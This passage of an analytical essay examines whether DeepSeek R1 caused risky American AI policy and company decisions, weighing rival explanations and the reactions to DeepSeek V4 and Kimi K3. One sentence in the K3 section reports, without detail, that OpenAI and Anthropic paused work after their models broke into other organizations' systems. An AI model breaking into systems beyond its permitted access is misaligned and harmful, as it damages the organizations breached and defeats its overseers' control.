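| End of Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably raised |

The bans, OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning, and Baidu's release are the best evidence that R1 changed anything. All three came after the shock and departed from earlier policy, and the people who made these decisions cited DeepSeek. None of the three clearly raised risk.

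Five decisions raised risk or may have, but none of the people who made them cited DeepSeek at the time. Trump revoked Biden's order before the shock, and OpenAI had begun shortening its tests in 2024. The refusal in Paris changed very little. The common-cause explanation therefore depends mostly on two company policies, OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise. Both policies were new, and both companies were thinking about less careful competitors, but neither company named DeepSeek or China.

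Supporters of the common-cause explanation can fairly object that R1 could have influenced these choices by changing the political mood, without being cited. Anthropic did give the political climate as a reason, and R1 had some influence on that climate. But setting citations aside removes the easiest way to check the claim, so supporters would need to show that such policies became more common after January 2025 than the earlier trend would predict.

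The chip decisions also don't fit the claim that R1 was a common cause of risky choices. If Nvidia's sales to China are dangerous, the H20 license requirement lowered risk and the H200 decision raised it, and the reverse is true if Nvidia's argument is right. Either way, if R1 influenced both decisions, it raised risk in one case and lowered it in the other.

The explanation that R1 served as a justification fits the White House better, at least in early 2025, because Sacks cited R1 to support a decision Trump had already made.

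### Other common causes

Several other things changed at about the same time, and any of them could have made the decisions cluster. Every number in the invented example would be the same if the "shock" were a change of government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that something can satisfy all of the principle's probability conditions without being a common cause.

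Trump's earlier promises, his distrust of international agreements and his trade truce with Xi can explain, without R1, the revocation of Biden's order, the refusal in Paris and the H200 decision. His election doesn't explain why Baidu published its weights or why OpenAI showed more of its models' reasoning.

OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1, before R1. Even if DeepSeek had never existed, these models would have made chips like the H20 more valuable, left less time to test each new version, and raised the question of whether to show users a chain of thought.

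China would have had reasoning models without R1, since Alibaba and Moonshot had developed their own. Neither company's model caused a panic, so R1's combination of price, performance and open weights mattered. But another Chinese company might have offered a similar combination within months. If so, R1 changed the timing of the shock more than its eventual effects.

**Competition among American companies** is the most convincing alternative explanation for the companies' risky choices. It fits both OpenAI's shorter testing and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, because each company's closest rivals were American.

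R1 could also be a cause alongside these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two events with two separate common causes will still be correlated after an analyst accounts for one of them. R1 may also have acted through the other causes, for example by giving officials who already wanted fewer rules a better argument. The evidence doesn't show how much of the clustering is due to each cause.

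### What happened after V4 and Kimi K3

If any strong Chinese model pushes Americans toward risky choices, DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 should have done so too. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and Deccan Herald's *AI Model Release*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a subdued market reaction. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the announcement had followed a "rather predictable path". Investors had come to expect cheap, capable models from newcomers, as they had not in January 2025, when American technology shares were expensive and few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek.

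The White House published its memo on distillation the day before V4 came out, so the memo can't have been a response to V4's performance, although officials may have known a release was near. Daily Maverick presented the two announcements as closely connected. The government responded to V4 itself by having CAISI test it. It is unknown whether any American developer changed its plans because of V4.

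Kimi K3 surprised people much more. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026), a CNN report, says Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within two days because it had run out of computing capacity. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) says the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". But one analyst told Liu that the general gap was three to six months, and another doubted that K3 was nearly equal to the best American models on real work.

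The Trump administration responded mainly with accusations and threats. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for companies that stole intellectual property in this way. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official also claimed Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed the claim.

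Anthropic's head of policy accused Moonshot of "IP theft and industrial espionage". Moonshot denied distilling American models, and Liu reports that most analysts found the accusation unlikely. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research argued that American companies had released their latest models too recently, and to too few people, for Moonshot to have trained on them. Researchers also complained that the government had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

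The debate then moved to whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models (Feng 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Some people thought bans would not address the real problem. The columnist Thorbecke argued in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that the United States was falling behind in open models and that Silicon Valley had begun to see them as essential. Semafor's technology editor said in *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that governments "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen their own defenses.

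Chow lists three questions Washington faced after K3: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. In January 2025, Trump and Sacks had linked R1 to removing rules on American companies. Eighteen months later, two of the three questions were about adding restrictions. The same kind of shock can evidently lead to different policies, depending on who is in power and what else worries them.

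American developers did not all speed up after K3 either. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August because their models had broken into other organizations' systems. That month, Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Meta also released an open-weight model in August, but it is unknown whether K3 influenced the timing.

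K3 was at least as close to the frontier as R1 had been, so its aftermath is evidence against a general rule that a strong Chinese model makes American companies less careful. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the break-ins gave the companies an unusually strong reason to stop. R1 might also have changed people's beliefs so much that K3 had less to change. The analyst Poe Zhao told Liu that DeepSeek had been a surprise, whereas K3 suggested that Chinese progress was becoming repeatable.

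If R1 had a lasting effect of this kind, it should show up when comparing 2024 with 2025, not in the reaction to K3. But in 2024, before R1's release, OpenAI had already done GPT-4o's safety testing in one week, and California's governor had already vetoed the state's stricter safety bill.

### One episode and a dozen chosen cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has another example, closer to R1 than the theater troupe. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both seem to descend from a fried dish that the Moors made in medieval Spain. It is reasonable to call that dish their common cause, but Reichenbach's principle doesn't apply because the example involves no probabilities. The spread of the recipe and the release of R1 each happened only once, so the table can be used to trace individual decisions but not to measure how strongly they were correlated.

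Measuring that would require many competitive shocks and many quiet periods for comparison. A researcher could count the risky choices that a fixed group of companies and governments made in the three months after each surprising release and in other three-month periods. V4 and K3 bring the number of recent Chinese examples to only three, far too few, and one of them hardly surprised anyone. Quiet periods are also hard to find because some company releases an important model almost every month.

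News reports can't fill the gap, because reporters often infer a cause from the order of events. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI "responded to DeepSeek-R1 by releasing o3-mini", although OpenAI had announced the launch window in December. The Center also criticized OpenAI for releasing its deep research tool without a system card, which it considered an apparent breach of the company's voluntary commitments. A reader could easily conclude from these two statements that R1 made OpenAI skip the system card, but the Center doesn't claim that.

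Quotations from experts can have the same problem. Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, describes an arms race "triggered by recent panic" over DeepSeek. Those are Clarke's own words, introducing a warning from Bengio. Bengio himself said that DeepSeek had sped up the race, which implies that it was already under way.

Statements by the decision-makers are better evidence but can also mislead. Politicians gain from linking a policy to the week's biggest story, while companies have good reason not to admit that a rival made them hurry. Relying on these statements will therefore tend to overstate R1's influence on politics and understate its influence on safety testing.

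The choice of cases matters at least as much, because all 12 decisions in the table come from areas where people already suspected that R1 had mattered. Searching for risky decisions made after R1 guarantees that every case passes two of the four tests, that the decision was risky and that it came after R1. The search also misses occasions when people stayed cautious, as California did when it passed a safety law in September 2025.

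A fairer method is to choose a type of decision first and then include every example, whatever it shows. Safety reports for major models are a good candidate because their dates are public. The seven releases compared earlier show no obvious change in January 2025, but they are too few to rule out an effect.
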